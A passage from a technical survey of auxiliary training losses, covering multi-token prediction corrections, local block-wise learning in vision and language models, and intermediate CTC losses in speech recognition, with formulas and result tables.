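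More generally, let $\pi$ be the true probabilities of the token given the text before it. The residual then has two parts of its own:

$$W^\top (q - x) = W^\top (q - \pi) + W^\top (\pi - x)$$

Part of the residual is the main head's error, which shrinks as the model improves. The rest is random variation in which token occurs, and it averages zero but never goes away. The residual should therefore become noisier relative to its useful content as models grow.

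Teoh's measurements are consistent with this. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance across batches. The residual's ratio was 4.1 times lower than the self-distillation part's in a model with 167 million parameters, and 4.6 times lower in one with 1.2 billion. Yet the residual made up about 80% of the multi-token gradient that reached the trunk. Moving the trunk's output one step along the self-distillation part lowered the next-token loss, but a step along the residual raised it, so the residual also conflicts with the main loss.

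### Removing the residual

Teoh's correction, Soft-MTP, removes the residual from the gradient that trains the trunk and the extra heads. It adds a term to the hidden state $h_t^{(0)}$ from which the main head makes its prediction:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \text{sg}\!\left(h_{t-k}^{(k)}\right) - h_{t-k}^{(k)} \right]$$

where $\text{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. Each bracket equals zero, so the model's predictions don't change. In the backward pass, however, the stop-gradient blocks the first term in the bracket, and the second carries the main head's gradient to the extra head with its sign reversed. That gradient is $W^\top(q - x)$, the residual, so the two cancel and only the self-distillation part remains. The change takes one line of code. Computing the divergence directly gave similar accuracy but needed 21 gigabytes more memory than standard multi-token training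 in the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

The table compares three versions of that model, trained on the same amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and lower is better. For the math and code tests, Teoh discarded the extra heads and trained each model further on suitable material, using only the next-token loss. A code problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts is correct.

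| Measure | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on educational web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average on eight language tests (%) | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |
| HumanEval, 64 attempts (%) | 39.02 | 40.85 | 43.90 |
| MBPP, 64 attempts (%) | 58.80 | 59.80 | 61.00 |
| Grade-school math (%) | 47.69 | 48.60 | 49.66 |
| Competition math (%) | 24.80 | 23.20 | 25.00 |

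Standard multi-token prediction made the model worse at the main task, predicting the next token, and the correction recovered only about half of that decline. Both forms still improved the code scores, so perplexity alone would misrank models meant to write code. The improvements are modest. The three HumanEval scores correspond to solving 64, 67 and 72 of its 164 problems. On MBPP, the three models were within half a point of each other with 16 attempts instead of 64.

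The comparison also doesn't account for the computation the extra heads require. Training with three extra heads took about 26% more computation per token, which could have been used to train the next-token model on more text. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) similarly criticizes DeepSeek-V3's own test of multi-token prediction for not addressing the additional training time.

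### Other remedies

In *AdaMTP*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) also blame noisy gradients, but remove them by dropping the auxiliary losses for predictions that cross a point where the next token suddenly becomes much harder to predict, such as the start of a new idea. They tested this on three existing models during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training after pretraining. Standard multi-token training gave all three a lower average score than next-token training did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 62.92 with next-token training, 61.60 with standard multi-token training and 63.19 with their method. All three scores were below the 64.95 that Qwen2.5-7B had before fine-tuning.

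Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECHO* that the extra modules absorb most of the training signal, so too little of it improves the trunk. Instead of using separate modules, their model reapplies the trunk's last layer to predict each further token. Predicting three extra tokens instead of one raised its average over 14 benchmarks by 0.63 points, compared with 0.16 points for DeepSeek-style modules. Its advantage was mainly in reasoning and code. On question answering and multiple choice, the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

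Reusing the last layer three times at every training step takes a lot of computation, so Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing the number of extra tokens at random. They used one extra token in 60% of training steps, two in 30% and three in 10%. This halved the extra computation and left the average score almost unchanged, at 36.34 instead of 36.36.

Engineers who only want faster generation can leave multi-token prediction out of pretraining and train a drafter afterwards. The main model is frozen during this later training, so it can't be harmed. According to Teoh, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recently switched to such a drafter, called DSpark. But a drafter trained later usually learns from much less text, and Zhou and colleagues found that their jointly trained model had longer drafts accepted on open-ended writing. The reasons to include multi-token prediction in pretraining are therefore better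 drafts and accuracy gains, though the accuracy gains remain uneven.

### Coarser targets

The exact token several places ahead is often unpredictable, so some newer auxiliary losses train the model to predict something less detailed. Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) describe three in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*. Future summary prediction trains the model to predict a compressed description of later text, either an unordered collection of words or features from a second model that processes the text backwards. Another loss trains the model to predict only the relative order of upcoming tokens and needs a single extra head. Next concept prediction trains the model to predict targets that each represent a segment of several tokens.

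Peng and colleagues' own method changes the main loss instead of adding an auxiliary one. In the first phase of training, the model takes as input averages of several consecutive token vectors and predicts which tokens come in the next group, regardless of their order. Ordinary next-token training follows. With this method, a model with 10 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active at a time, reached a slightly lower loss in 4,768 GPU-hours than it did with standard training in 12,311, although it processed about twice as much text.

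## Can each part of a network learn from its own local loss?

A network can learn without passing gradients through all its layers. In local learning, the network is divided into blocks, and no gradient passes between them. Each block except the last has its own auxiliary head and loss, and the last block trains on the main loss. Networks split into two blocks are often nearly as accurate as those trained end to end, and some image classifiers match them. With more blocks, accuracy usually falls, probably because the early blocks no longer learn what the later ones need.

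### Blocking the gradient between blocks

Let $F_1, \dots, F_K$ be the blocks, $x$ the input and $y$ the correct answer. With $\text{sg}$ for the stop-gradient, the forward pass is

$$h_1 = F_1(x), \qquad h_k = F_k(\text{sg}(h_{k-1})) \quad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, K$$

Each block except the last has an auxiliary head $g_k$, and training minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{main}}(h_K, y) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \ell_k(g_k(h_k), y)$$

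Although the objective is a sum, block $k$ and its head receive a gradient only from $\ell_k$. No weight receives gradients from more than one loss, so the losses can't conflict, and multiplying a loss by a constant only changes the step size in its block. With $K = 1$, this is ordinary end-to-end training. The blocks have separate weights, unlike the passes of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

As in that model, blocking gradients saves memory, because each block can run its backward pass immediately and then discard its stored values.

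Local losses also save time when the blocks run on separate processors. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of waiting. Forward locking means a layer must wait for its input from the layers before it. Update locking means it can't adjust its weights until the later layers have processed the example, and backward locking means it must also wait for their backward passes. Local losses remove update and backward locking, but not forward locking. They also halve the traffic between processors, because no gradients are sent back.

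The drawback of local losses is that later layers can no longer correct earlier ones. If the third block would work better with a different feature from the first, the first block receives no training signal to learn that feature. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Allen-Zhu and Li that, for restricted classes of functions, layerwise training can't match joint training for this reason.

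### Predicted gradients and greedy training

Jaderberg and colleagues tried to remove the wait while still training every layer for the final loss. They attached a small model $M_i$ to layer $i$ that predicts the gradient from the layer's output:

$$\hat{\delta}_i = M_i(h_i)$$

The layer updates immediately with this synthetic gradient. When the true gradient $\delta_i$ arrives, $M_i$ learns to reduce $\|\hat{\delta}_i - \delta_i\|^2$. If every layer has such a model, each model's target is itself a prediction, passed back through one layer. Training nevertheless remained stable, and DeepMind's *Decoupled Neural Interfaces Using Synthetic Gradients* applied the method to convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues, 2017) proved that the method converges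 for linear and deep linear networks, but found that on practical problems it gives the layers drastically different representations.

Synthetic gradients scaled poorly. A model has to predict a gradient with as many numbers as the layer's output, which is a lot for a large image, and its predictions can become outdated as the layer changes.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained the early layers without a global loss. They trained each layer with a small classifier on top, then froze the layer, discarded the classifier and trained the next layer on the frozen layer's outputs. With linear classifiers, an eight-layer network reached 58.1% accuracy on ImageNet, above the 56.5% of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning prominent in 2012. Adding one convolutional layer to each classifier raised accuracy to 65.7%, and adding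 two raised it to 69.7%.

Larger heads probably help for the same reason they do in deep supervision, which is that they leave a layer freer to keep features that need further processing. On CIFAR-10, linear heads made the early layers' features separable sooner, but deeper heads led to more separable features at the end.

In *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) trained all the blocks at the same time, each on the still-changing outputs of the block below. They kept the heads to about 5% of the network's computation or less. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images for which each network's top prediction was correct. The first row comes from the 2018 paper and the rest from the 2019 one.

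| Network | Division | Local losses | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | one layer at a time | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| VGG-13 | 10 blocks | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| VGG-13 | 4 blocks | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| VGG-19 | 4 blocks | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| VGG-19 | 2 blocks | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 2 blocks | 74.5 | 74.4 |

In the 2019 comparison, local losses did about as well as a joint gradient when the network was split into a few large blocks. However, the comparison used a shortened training schedule, and ResNet-152 reaches 78.3% accuracy when fully trained. With a longer schedule, either method might have come out ahead.

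### Information that later layers need

Early heads can suppress details that later layers need, which is also the main objection to local losses. Suppose an input has three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the first block can pass on only two. The correct answer is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $c$ matches the answer 80% of the time. A linear head can get 80% right from $c$, but at most 75% from $a$ and $b$, because no straight line separates the cases where they differ from the cases where they agree. The local loss therefore favors passing on $c$, which limits the second block to 80%. The joint loss is lowest when the first block passes on $a$ and $b$, because the second block can then compute the answer exactly.

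Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, found evidence of such information loss in a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. To estimate how much information about the class and the image remained at each layer, they trained new classifiers and image decoders on the layer's frozen outputs. In the end-to-end network, class information stayed constant while image information declined gradually. In the network trained with local losses, both dropped within the first few blocks. Its early features separated the classes better than those of the end-to-end network, but its later blocks hardly improved on them.

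The companion losses in Deeply-Supervised Nets improved accuracy, but the main loss still trained the early layers and could make them keep details that their own classifiers didn't use.

The remedy, called InfoPro, adds a reconstruction loss to each block's label loss:

$$\ell_k = \lambda_1 \, R(x \mid h_k) + \lambda_2 \, \text{CE}(y \mid h_k)$$

Here $R$ is a small decoder's error in reconstructing the original image from the block's output, and $\text{CE}$ is the usual classification loss. Reconstruction preserves information because

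$$I(h_k; x) \geq H(x) - R(x \mid h_k)$$

where $I(h_k; x)$ is the information that the block's output holds about the image and $H(x)$ is a constant. Reducing the error raises the guaranteed minimum. Reconstruction alone would also preserve irrelevant details, such as the weather in a photograph of a car, and would give the block no reason to learn about classes. The label loss supplies that reason. In tuning experiments, the first block did best with a small label weight and a later block with a larger one.

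The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in percent. End-to-end training had an error of 7.37%. The methods in the second and third columns use similar heads, so the difference between their errors comes mainly from reconstruction.

| Blocks | Label loss, simple head | Label loss, larger head | Label loss and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.30 | 8.69 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 16.07 | 11.48 | 8.64 |
| 8 | 21.19 | 14.17 | 11.40 |
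| 16 | 24.59 | 16.21 | 14.23 |

With four blocks, reconstruction closed most of the remaining gap with end-to-end training, but with 16 the error was still almost twice as high. A version with a different label loss, which compares images within a batch, lowered that error to 12.75%.

With two blocks on ImageNet, InfoPro reduced ResNet-152's error from 21.60% to 21.45% and cut memory from 26.3 to 15.5 gigabytes per processor. But checkpointing also saves memory, by discarding most layer outputs and recomputing them during the backward pass. On a 110-layer network, checkpointing saved 58% of the memory without changing the gradient or the error, and took 27.5% more time. InfoPro with three blocks saved 55% and took 7.5% more time, but the error rose from 6.50% to 6.74%.

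A local loss can also avoid labels altogether. In Greedy InfoMax, which Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) introduced in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, each block learns to match nearby patches of the same image. Let $z_t$ be a block's output for one patch and $z_{t+j}$ its output for a patch $j$ rows below. The block gives each pair of outputs a score,

$$f_j(z_{t+j}, z_t) = \exp(z_{t+j}^\top W_j z_t)$$

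and must score the true lower patch above randomly chosen ones. Neighboring patches usually show the same object in the same light, so the block has to preserve much of what they share, whether or not it already helps to name the object.

On STL-10, which has few labeled photographs and many unlabeled ones, three isolated blocks reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for a similar contrastive loss trained end to end. The end-to-end score varied by about three points between runs, so the two methods are effectively tied. When the losses used labels, isolating the blocks lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 65.2%. This suggests that blocking the gradient does less harm when the local loss preserves information.

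### Forward-forward and denoising blocks

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes each layer as having an objective called "goodness", which training raises on positive data, such as an image with its correct label, and lowers on negative data, such as an image with a wrong label. Hinton was partly motivated by biology, since brains have no known equivalent of backpropagation. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that the method in effect trains a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each. Its losses are therefore about as local as those of the linear heads on ImageNet.

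In *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025), a 12-layer image transformer trained with forward-forward reached 7.85% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.25% for backpropagation. The paper's own method reached 59.30% with three blocks of four layers. The forward-forward score comes from the designers of a competing method, and more tuning might have improved it, but the gap is very large.

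DiffusionBlocks (Shing et al.) trains each block on a different task. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and a model can learn each step separately. DiffusionBlocks treats the blocks of a network as such steps. During training, block $k$ receives the input $x$ and a noisy copy of the answer, $y + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and its strength $\sigma$ lies in a range reserved for that block. The block learns to recover $y$. At inference, the first block starts from pure noise and each block removes part of it. Because the training inputs don't come from earlier blocks, the method also removes forward locking.

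This method also gets worse when the blocks are too small. FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), was 12.09 for an image generator trained end to end, 9.90 with two blocks and 14.43 with six. On text, training with four blocks produced samples about as good as ordinary training did, but Shing and colleagues didn't report the usual next-token perplexity, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of other language models.

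### Local losses in language-model pretraining

Moon and colleagues measured the cost of local losses on next-token prediction in October 2026. They trained transformers with about 125 million and 400 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, dividing each into one, two or four equal blocks. Every block except the last had one of three heads:

- The simplest head was a small feed-forward network with a next-token loss.
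- A larger head added one transformer layer.
- The third design also trained the first block's head to predict the token after next, and left the other heads unchanged.

The table shows how much higher the loss is than with end-to-end training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, in nats per token. The larger model's increases of 0.112 and 0.027 correspond to about 12% and 3% higher perplexity.

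| Model and blocks | Simplest head | Transformer head | Transformer head, two tokens at first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 2 blocks | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125M, 4 blocks | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
| 400M, 2 blocks | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400M, 4 blocks | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

Going from two blocks to four at least doubled the gap in every column. The losses of the individual blocks suggest why. With four blocks and only next-token losses, the first block's head predicted the next token almost as well as the complete model, and each later block added little. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia", because each block predicts the next token itself instead of preparing features for later blocks. They note that similar losses don't prove that the first block discarded any particular information.

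Predicting the second token helped only at the first boundary. When all three auxiliary heads of the 400-million-parameter model predicted two tokens, the gap was 0.086, worse than the 0.075 with next-token losses alone. Moon and colleagues suggest that an early block has many layers above it that can use broad information about upcoming text, while near the output the harder second target competes with the next-token loss and too few layers remain to benefit. They ran each configuration only once, but the 0.013 difference between the two best four-block designs for the larger model is about five times the variation they measured between identical runs.

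The contrastive loss from Greedy InfoMax failed on text because the model learned to match hidden states by their position in the sequence, without learning about their content. After Moon and colleagues prevented that, the model matched states using clues about which document they came from. Even with a next-token loss added, the gap for two blocks was 0.154 nats, larger than the gap for four blocks with the simplest head. A local loss therefore has to preserve information that is relevant to the task.

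Splitting the larger model into four blocks reduced peak memory per processor from 29.2 gibibytes to between 14.5 and 15.8. The reduction was less than fourfold because every head computes a score for each of 32,000 possible tokens. With four blocks, the heads also increased training computation by 27% to 48% for the larger model and 57% to 97% for the smaller one. The loss comparison holds the amount of text constant and doesn't account for this extra computation, so the gaps would be larger at equal computation.

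*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for larger models, with 340 million to 2 billion parameters. The heads convert hidden states into token scores using a read-only copy of the final block's matrix from the previous training step, instead of learning their own matrices. No gradient passes between blocks, but the copy gives every block information about how the final block currently represents tokens.

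With two blocks, perplexity was 3.6% higher than with backpropagation in the smallest model and 3.1% higher in the largest. With four blocks, the gap shrank from 11.2% to 6.1%. The fixed training set of 15 billion tokens may partly explain this trend, because larger models had less text per parameter. However, the gap formed during the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed level, which is evidence against this explanation. Moon and colleagues, who trained larger models on more text, also saw the four-block gap shrink with size, but two of their three two-block gaps grew slightly.

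Yin and colleagues also found that their local training method trained a 96-layer model spread over eight processors up to 1.44 times as fast as the best standard schedule they tested, because it saved memory and so allowed larger batches. On 24-layer models with batches of equal size, it ran at only 0.72 to 0.91 times the standard speed. Limiting the link between two processors to one gigabit per second slowed local training by 1.2% and backpropagation by 51%.

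### What a joint gradient adds

Yin and colleagues separate the gradient at a block's output into three factors, which makes the difference between joint and local training precise. For joint training and local training respectively,

$$g_k = M_k^\top W^\top \delta, \qquad \hat{g}_k = J_k^\top W_k^\top \delta_k$$

The error $\delta$ is the difference between the predicted and correct token probabilities at the end of the network, and $\delta_k$ is the same difference at the block's own head. The matrices $W$ and $W_k$ produce the token scores. $M_k$ describes how the network's last hidden state responds to a small change in the block's output, and $J_k$ describes how the head responds.

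Sharing the matrix makes $W_k$ nearly equal to $W$. In a 40-million-parameter model, this raised the cosine between the local and joint gradients from 0.52 to 0.70, where 1 would mean the same direction. The gradients still differ in the other two factors. The joint gradient emphasizes examples that the whole network gets wrong, while the local gradient also gives weight to examples that later layers would have handled. The joint gradient also changes features in ways that later layers can use, while the local gradient improves them for a head that will be discarded.

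Joint training thus lets layers take on different roles. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) attributes joint training's advantage over layerwise training to this specialization, which is consistent with the nearly identical block losses that Moon and colleagues found. Specialization across blocks matters much more when a block has only a few layers than when the network is split into two large blocks, since the layers within a large block can still coordinate with each other.

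Specialization also makes a network's intermediate layers harder to read. When Yin and colleagues applied the final matrix to the intermediate layers of a model trained end to end, the predictions matched the model's final ones only 16% to 51% of the time. Predictions from the heads of their locally trained blocks matched 71% to 75% of the time. These are side heads, so later blocks receive the hidden states, not the predictions.

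Limiting how far back the gradient reaches can help when a model is already trained. *Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapted pretrained language models to new tasks while keeping the task gradient out of the early layers. The paper reports competitive results with less memory and better retention of earlier abilities. The early layers had already learned general features from a joint gradient in pretraining, and a narrow task required little change to them.

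## What does a CTC loss add to a speech recognizer?

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a loss for training a network to turn audio into text when the training transcripts don't mark when each letter is spoken. Some recognizers use it as their main loss. Others produce the text with a decoder that can draw on any part of the audio, and add CTC as an auxiliary loss to help the decoder follow the speech in order. Researchers have also applied CTC at middle layers, and in some designs the later layers receive a middle layer's draft transcript.

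### Frames, blanks and paths

A recognizer divides audio into short frames, and a recording usually has many more frames than its transcript has letters. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced a loss that doesn't require anyone to mark which frames belong to which letter. For every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter and to an extra "blank" symbol, which means no letter is output there. A path is a choice of one symbol per frame. CTC converts a path into text by merging adjacent repeats and then removing the blanks. The path h-h-e-e-l-blank-l-l-o becomes "hello", but without the blank it would become "helo".

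Many paths give the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. For audio $x$ with $T$ frames and a transcript $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in B^{-1}(y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{CTC}} = -\ln P(y \mid x)$$

where $B^{-1}(y)$ is the set of paths that collapse to $y$ and $p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$ is the probability of the path's symbol at frame $t$.

Suppose a recording has two frames, the only symbols are "a" and blank, and the correct transcript is "a". The network assigns "a" probability 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second.

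| Path | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| a, blank | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | a |
| blank, a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | a |
| blank, blank | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | (empty) |

The first three paths sum to 0.8, so the loss is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22.

Real recordings have too many paths to list. A transcript of 50 letters, none repeated, has more than $10^{40}$ paths over 100 frames, by a formula in Hannun (2017), *Sequence Modeling With CTC*. The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them by merging all paths that have reached the same point in the transcript at the same frame. In the example, paths on "a" after the first frame have a probability of 0.6, and paths still on the opening blank have 0.4. Both groups can be on "a" in the second frame, which gives (0.6 + 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.5. Only the first group can move to a closing blank, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The total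 is again 0.8. For 100 frames and 50 letters, the algorithm takes about 10,000 such steps.

The simplest way to decode a transcript is to take the most likely symbol in each frame and collapse the result. This greedy method can miss the most likely text. If "a" has a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6 in each of two frames, the best single path is two blanks, at 0.36, but the three paths for "a" sum to 0.64.

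Graves and colleagues observed that trained CTC networks usually predict letters in short spikes separated by blanks. Such spikes are enough to make the loss low. If "a" were certain in the first frame of the example, the total would be 1 whatever the second frame's probabilities were. The spikes therefore show the order of the letters and roughly where they occur, but not how long each sound lasts.

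CTC's main weakness is that it multiplies the frames' probabilities as if they were independent given the audio. In Hannun's example, a speaker says "triple A", which could also be written as "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the next should almost certainly be "A" too, and if it is "t", the next should be "r". A CTC network can't represent this dependence because it sets the probabilities for each frame without using the symbols chosen for the others.

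### Keeping an attention decoder in order

An attention decoder writes one letter at a time and takes the letters it has already written as input, so it can stay with "AAA" once it has started. For output letter $u$, it gives every encoder frame $l$ a weight $a_{u,l}$ and receives the weighted average of the frames' vectors:

$$c_u = \sum_l a_{u,l} \, h_l, \qquad \sum_l a_{u,l} = 1$$

This formula doesn't require the weights to move forward through the audio from one letter to the next. That suits translation, where word order changes, but letters in a transcript follow the order of the speech. Kim, Hori and Watanabe (2016), in *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning*, found that noise easily corrupts the alignment and that long recordings make the alignment hard to learn at the start of training. Engineers had been limiting attention to a window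 of frames, but they had to choose the window's settings by hand.

Kim and colleagues attached a CTC head to the encoder and trained both heads on the same transcript:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{CTC}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{attention}}$$

Every path in the CTC sum runs from left to right. The CTC loss imposes this order only on its own head, because it sends no gradient to the decoder or its attention weights. It presumably helps the decoder by training the encoder to represent each letter near the frames where it is spoken, which makes the relevant encoder outputs easier to pick out with attention.

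They tested weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on two sets of newspaper text read aloud (WSJ) and on CHiME-4, which was recorded on a tablet in places such as a café and a street junction. The table shows character error rates, which are the number of inserted, deleted and substituted characters as a percentage of the correct transcript's length.

| Training | WSJ, 81 hours | WSJ, 15 hours | CHiME-4, 18 hours |
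|---|---|---|---|
| CTC only | 8.97 | 20.34 | 48.79 |
| Attention only | 8.17 | 17.01 | 47.58 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 7.36 | 14.53 | 44.99 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 8.31 | 16.24 | 46.49 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 8.45 | 21.30 | 48.34 |

On all three, the smallest weight worked best and the largest did worse than attention alone, although larger weights sped up early learning. In one noisy recording that Kim and colleagues examined, the jointly trained decoder had an orderly alignment by the fifth pass through the data, while the decoder trained alone still lacked one after the ninth.

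The CTC loss probably does more than improve alignment in noise. Relative to attention alone, adding it reduced the error by 5.4% on the noisy recordings but by 14.6% on the 15 hours of clean speech. Kim and colleagues suggest that CTC may also help the network generalize, which would make it partly a regularizer, like some early heads in image classifiers.

They discarded the CTC head after training. Hori, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition*, kept it and chose the transcript with the highest combined score:

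$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left\{ \lambda \ln P_{\text{CTC}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \ln P_{\text{attention}}(y \mid x) \right\}$$

If the decoder skips a phrase, the CTC score of its transcript should be low, because CTC would have to label the frames containing that phrase as blank. The simpler way to use this score is to let the decoder produce complete candidates and then rescore them. A one-pass version also scores partial transcripts, using the total CTC probability of every transcript that begins with the same letters, so it can drop a bad candidate early.

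On Mandarin telephone calls, joint training reduced the character error rate from 37.8% to 36.6%, and one-pass decoding, which also uses the CTC head to choose the transcript, reduced it further to 33.9%. On the first of three sets of Japanese lectures, the corresponding rates were 11.4%, 10.5% and 10.0%. In Mandarin, decoding with the CTC head helped more than training with it. A CTC head used in decoding is no longer a side head, because deleting it would change the output.

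### A second CTC loss at the middle layer

A recognizer can do without the decoder and use CTC as its main loss. It then predicts all frames at once, which is much faster than writing letter by letter but usually less accurate. Lee and Watanabe (2021), in *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, improved such recognizers with a second CTC loss, for the same transcript, on the middle layer of the encoder:

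$$L = (1 - w) \, L_{\text{CTC}}(y, h_N) + w \, L_{\text{CTC}}(y, h_{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor}), \qquad w = 0.3$$

Here $h_N$ is the output of the last of $N$ layers. This is deep supervision with almost no extra components, because the middle and last layers share the projection that converts hidden vectors into symbol scores. The lower half of the network, followed by that projection, is a complete smaller recognizer. Lee and Watanabe ignored this smaller recognizer's predictions at test time.

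Lee and Watanabe designed the middle loss to complement stochastic depth, a regularizer that randomly skips layers during training. In a network with residual connections, skipping layer $l$ leaves $h_l = h_{l-1}$. They argue that stochastic depth does little for the lower layers, because some of the upper layers nearly always remain and the lower ones can rely on them. With their settings, a 24-layer network would skip its entire upper half less than once in 50 million training steps. The middle loss trains the lower half at every step as if the upper half had been skipped, alongside the normal training of the full network.

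The table shows word error rates on WSJ and on recorded TED talks (TED-LIUM2), and character error rates on the Mandarin collection AISHELL-1. A Conformer is a transformer with added convolutional layers.

| Network and training | WSJ | TED-LIUM2 | AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 24 layers | 13.9 | 12.2 | 5.9 |
| + middle loss | 12.4 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| + stochastic depth | 12.7 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
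| + both | 11.8 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| Conformer, 12 layers | 12.4 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| + middle loss | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| + stochastic depth | 10.8 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| + both | 9.9 | 9.9 | 5.2 |

The middle loss helped in every comparison, while stochastic depth made the Conformer worse on TED talks. The best error rates, 9.9% on WSJ and 5.2% on AISHELL-1, were close to the records at the time for slower recognizers with decoders (9.3% and 5.1%). The middle loss also reduced the WSJ error of a six-layer transformer from 21.1% to 18.3%, so the benefit isn't limited to networks deep enough to have trouble passing gradients down.

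Lee and Watanabe also tried using only one of the two losses at each training step, chosen at random so that the average loss was the same. In a 12-layer transformer, this reduced the WSJ error from 16.5% to 15.0%, whereas using a weighted sum of both losses at every step reduced it to 13.6%. They suspect that a step with only the middle loss lets the network lose features that only the last layer needs.

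The shared projection also makes the upper layers easier to remove. Lee, Kang and Watanabe (2021), in *Layer Pruning on Demand with Intermediate CTC*, compared layer outputs in a 24-layer network and found that the middle loss made layer 12's output much more similar to the last layer's. They then trained a network with equally weighted losses at layers 6, 12 and 24. When they cut it to 12 layers without retraining, it had nearly the same error rate as a 12-layer network trained separately with the same regularizers. A phone with a slow processor could therefore run only the first 12 layers.

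### Feeding the draft to later layers

In these recognizers, the middle layer's transcript is a side output that the upper layers never receive. Nozaki and Komatsu (2021), in *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR*, changed that with self-conditioned CTC. Let $Z_l$ be the symbol probabilities that layer $l$ predicts for every frame. A linear layer converts them back into a hidden vector, which the network adds to its features:

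$$h_l' = \text{LayerNorm}(h_l) + \text{Linear}(Z_l)$$

The next layer receives $h_l'$. The second term makes the draft transcript an intermediate output that later layers can use, and the first term is a bypass that carries everything else. Stacked hourglass networks feed their heatmaps forward in much the same way.

Feeding the draft forward weakens the effect of the independence assumption. The last layer still predicts each frame separately, but all of its predictions can now depend on the same draft. If the draft for "triple A" leans toward "AAA", the later layers can make the prediction at every frame consistent with "AAA".

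Nozaki and Komatsu used an 18-layer transformer with a loss at every third layer, and gave the five intermediate losses half the total weight. The results in the first two columns below are again measured in words, and those in the third are measured in characters.

| Recognizer | TED-LIUM2 | WSJ | AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC at the last layer only | 12.2 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
| + intermediate losses | 10.1 | 12.7 | 5.7 |
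| + drafts fed forward | 9.4 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| Attention decoder with a search over candidates | 9.2 | 10.3 | 5.4 |

On TED talks, self-conditioning took about 5% more time than ordinary CTC and was more than 130 times as fast as the decoder with search. It was weaker on WSJ, where the network outputs individual letters. Nozaki and Komatsu suspect that an encoder alone cannot easily capture all the dependencies between letters.

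The second and third rows differ mainly in whether later layers receive the drafts, so receiving them evidently helps. Adding more intermediate losses kept improving the self-conditioned network but did little for the version without feedback. In one TED talk, the drafts had "stable" at layer 3, "stbize" at layer 12, "stbilized" at layer 15 and then "stabilized". The network seems to correct the word gradually, though networks without feedback could also produce better transcripts at higher layers.

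The draft also allows leakage, because $Z_l$ contains a probability for every symbol in every frame and so shows which alternatives were close and when each sound occurred.

### Training on corrupted drafts

Later layers need to correct the many errors in an early layer's draft. *InterAug* (Nakagome, Komatsu and colleagues, 2022) trains them to do this by corrupting the drafts. Deletion replaces some predicted symbols with blanks, and insertion replaces some blanks with the next most likely symbol. Substitution draws each frame's symbol at random from the predicted probabilities, which can also turn blanks into letters or letters into blanks. The losses at later layers still use the correct transcript as their target. At test time, the drafts pass through unchanged.

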